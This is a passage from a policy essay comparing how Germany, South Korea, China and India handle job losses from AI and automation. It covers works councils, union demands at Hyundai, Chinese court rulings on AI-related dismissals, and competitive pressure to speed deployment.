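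In Germany, employees can elect a *works council* to represent them within a firm. The employer needs the council's consent for any technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes a lot of office software. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. But in January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because they used it through their own accounts in a web browser and the employer could not see what they did with it.

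German works councils have a right to consent to workplace surveillance, but they cannot forbid layoffs. When a larger firm plans to close a department, its council can delay the plan through negotiation and insist on a *social plan*, which usually includes severance pay. Workers often seek severance pay from the start. When TikTok decided in 2025 to replace about 150 content moderators in Berlin with AI and outside contractors, the moderators went on strike for higher severance pay and a longer notice period.

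The conservative welfare regime turns pressure to stop AI into pressure for a better settlement, at least for people with permanent contracts. It gives nothing to people firms have not hired. If dismissals are slow and expensive, employers can cut jobs by not replacing people who leave, which may partly explain the fall in permanent hiring of young people in France. Fewer than half of German employees have a works council, and small firms seldom have one.

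### South Korea: a strong union against the president

South Koreans were among the most afraid of AI in the OECD survey. Their country has more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than any other, about one for every ten. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor declared that no humanoid robot would enter the company's plants without the union's agreement. Hyundai, which controls the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, had just announced plans to use the robots in its factory in Georgia from 2028.

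South Korean President Lee Jae-myung, a centre-left former factory worker, did not take the Hyundai union's side. He compared the technology to a huge cart that nobody can avoid once it is rolling, and told people to prepare for it. His response matches what Chaudoin and Mangini's model implies for a country that wants to lead in robots. Still, the union has real power at Hyundai, and a law that took effect in March 2026 allows strikes over business decisions that affect working conditions. The union can probably win job guarantees for its own members, but only about one Korean worker in eight belongs to a union, mostly in large firms and the public sector.

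In 2017, South Korea somewhat reduced its tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax. Korean firms went on installing robots at one of the fastest rates in the world.

### China: judges protect the employee, planners promote AI

A court in Hangzhou ordered a company to pay 260,000 yuan, about $36,000, to an employee it had dismissed after AI took over his work, according to Le Recul. Decisions in Guangzhou and Beijing went the same way. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes it impossible to carry out, a rule meant for events such as a forced relocation. The judges reasoned that adopting AI is a company's own choice, so it does not count as such a change.

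French and Chinese law therefore start from opposite positions on the same dismissal, but the practical difference is smaller, since the Hangzhou company paid money and kept its AI. China's courts are also not bound by one another's decisions the way English or American courts are, so a worker elsewhere in China cannot be sure of the same result. Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases* that the State Council, China's cabinet, was working on comprehensive AI legislation in May.

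*China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reports that China's top leaders are pushing AI adoption while workers remain anxious in a sluggish economy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent of key sectors to use AI devices and software agents by 2027. Independent unions are illegal, so workers can press their claims only individually, through arbitration and the courts. Taxi drivers in Wuhan complained publicly about driverless taxis in 2024, but the driverless fleet kept growing.

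As with the layoffs at state firms, Beijing sets the policy and someone lower down takes the blame, in this case the individual employer. But courts can compensate only people who had a contract, so the rulings don't help the millions of graduates looking for a first job. The rulings also give firms another reason not to hire.

### India: a minister's veto and a weak union

India is one of the clearest cases anywhere of a government resisting AI deployment to protect jobs, although no law backs its position. Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, has said since 2017 that he will not allow driverless cars because they would take work from millions of drivers, and he repeated this in 2023. The promise appeals to drivers, who vote, and the government gave up little by making it because no Indian carmaker was about to sell such cars.

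Software workers have had no such protector. When Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of its staff, a small association of IT employees complained to the labour ministry. The company attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch rather than to AI, and went ahead. In November 2025 the government raised the size at which industrial firms need official permission for layoffs from 100 workers to 300.

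India buys most of its advanced AI from American companies, so by Chaudoin and Mangini's reasoning its nationalists should want to limit it. The government has mostly promoted Indian models instead. It also has a reason to avoid restrictions at home, since the outsourcing industry's customers are abroad. If an Indian firm refused to use AI, an American bank could replace the firm with AI directly.

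### The pressure to go faster

That fear of losing out to other countries affects nearly every government. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which would make AI companies pay into a fund for workers. She argued that the United States cannot leave workers behind if it wants to win the global competition over AI. Even a supporter of compensation presents it as a way to keep deploying AI. The White House's AI Action Plan aims to speed up the use of AI at work, according to Holzer's *The AI-Jobs Paradox*. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, which could threaten some of the state laws that slow deployment.

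The argument that slowing AI means falling behind rival countries is strongest for export industries and military uses, and weaker for services that people buy locally. Illinois loses little to China by requiring human therapists, and Indian taxi drivers do not compete with drivers in Shanghai. If governments restrict AI to save jobs, they will find it easiest in these local services. The office work most exposed to AI is often traded across borders, which makes it the hardest to protect.

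Governments with ageing populations have another reason to want AI. South Korean women have about 0.8 children on average, China's working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade, and large numbers of Germans born in the 1960s are retiring. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that differences in ageing account for about a third of the variation in robot use between countries. Firms bought machines where middle-aged workers were becoming scarce, so the machines displaced fewer people than they would have in a younger country. By this reasoning, India has the most to lose from AI because its labour force is still growing.

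AI may not fill the jobs that retiring workers leave. Germany and South Korea are short of nurses, carers and builders, whose work AI will probably take over last. A country can therefore have a labour shortage and angry displaced office workers at the same time.
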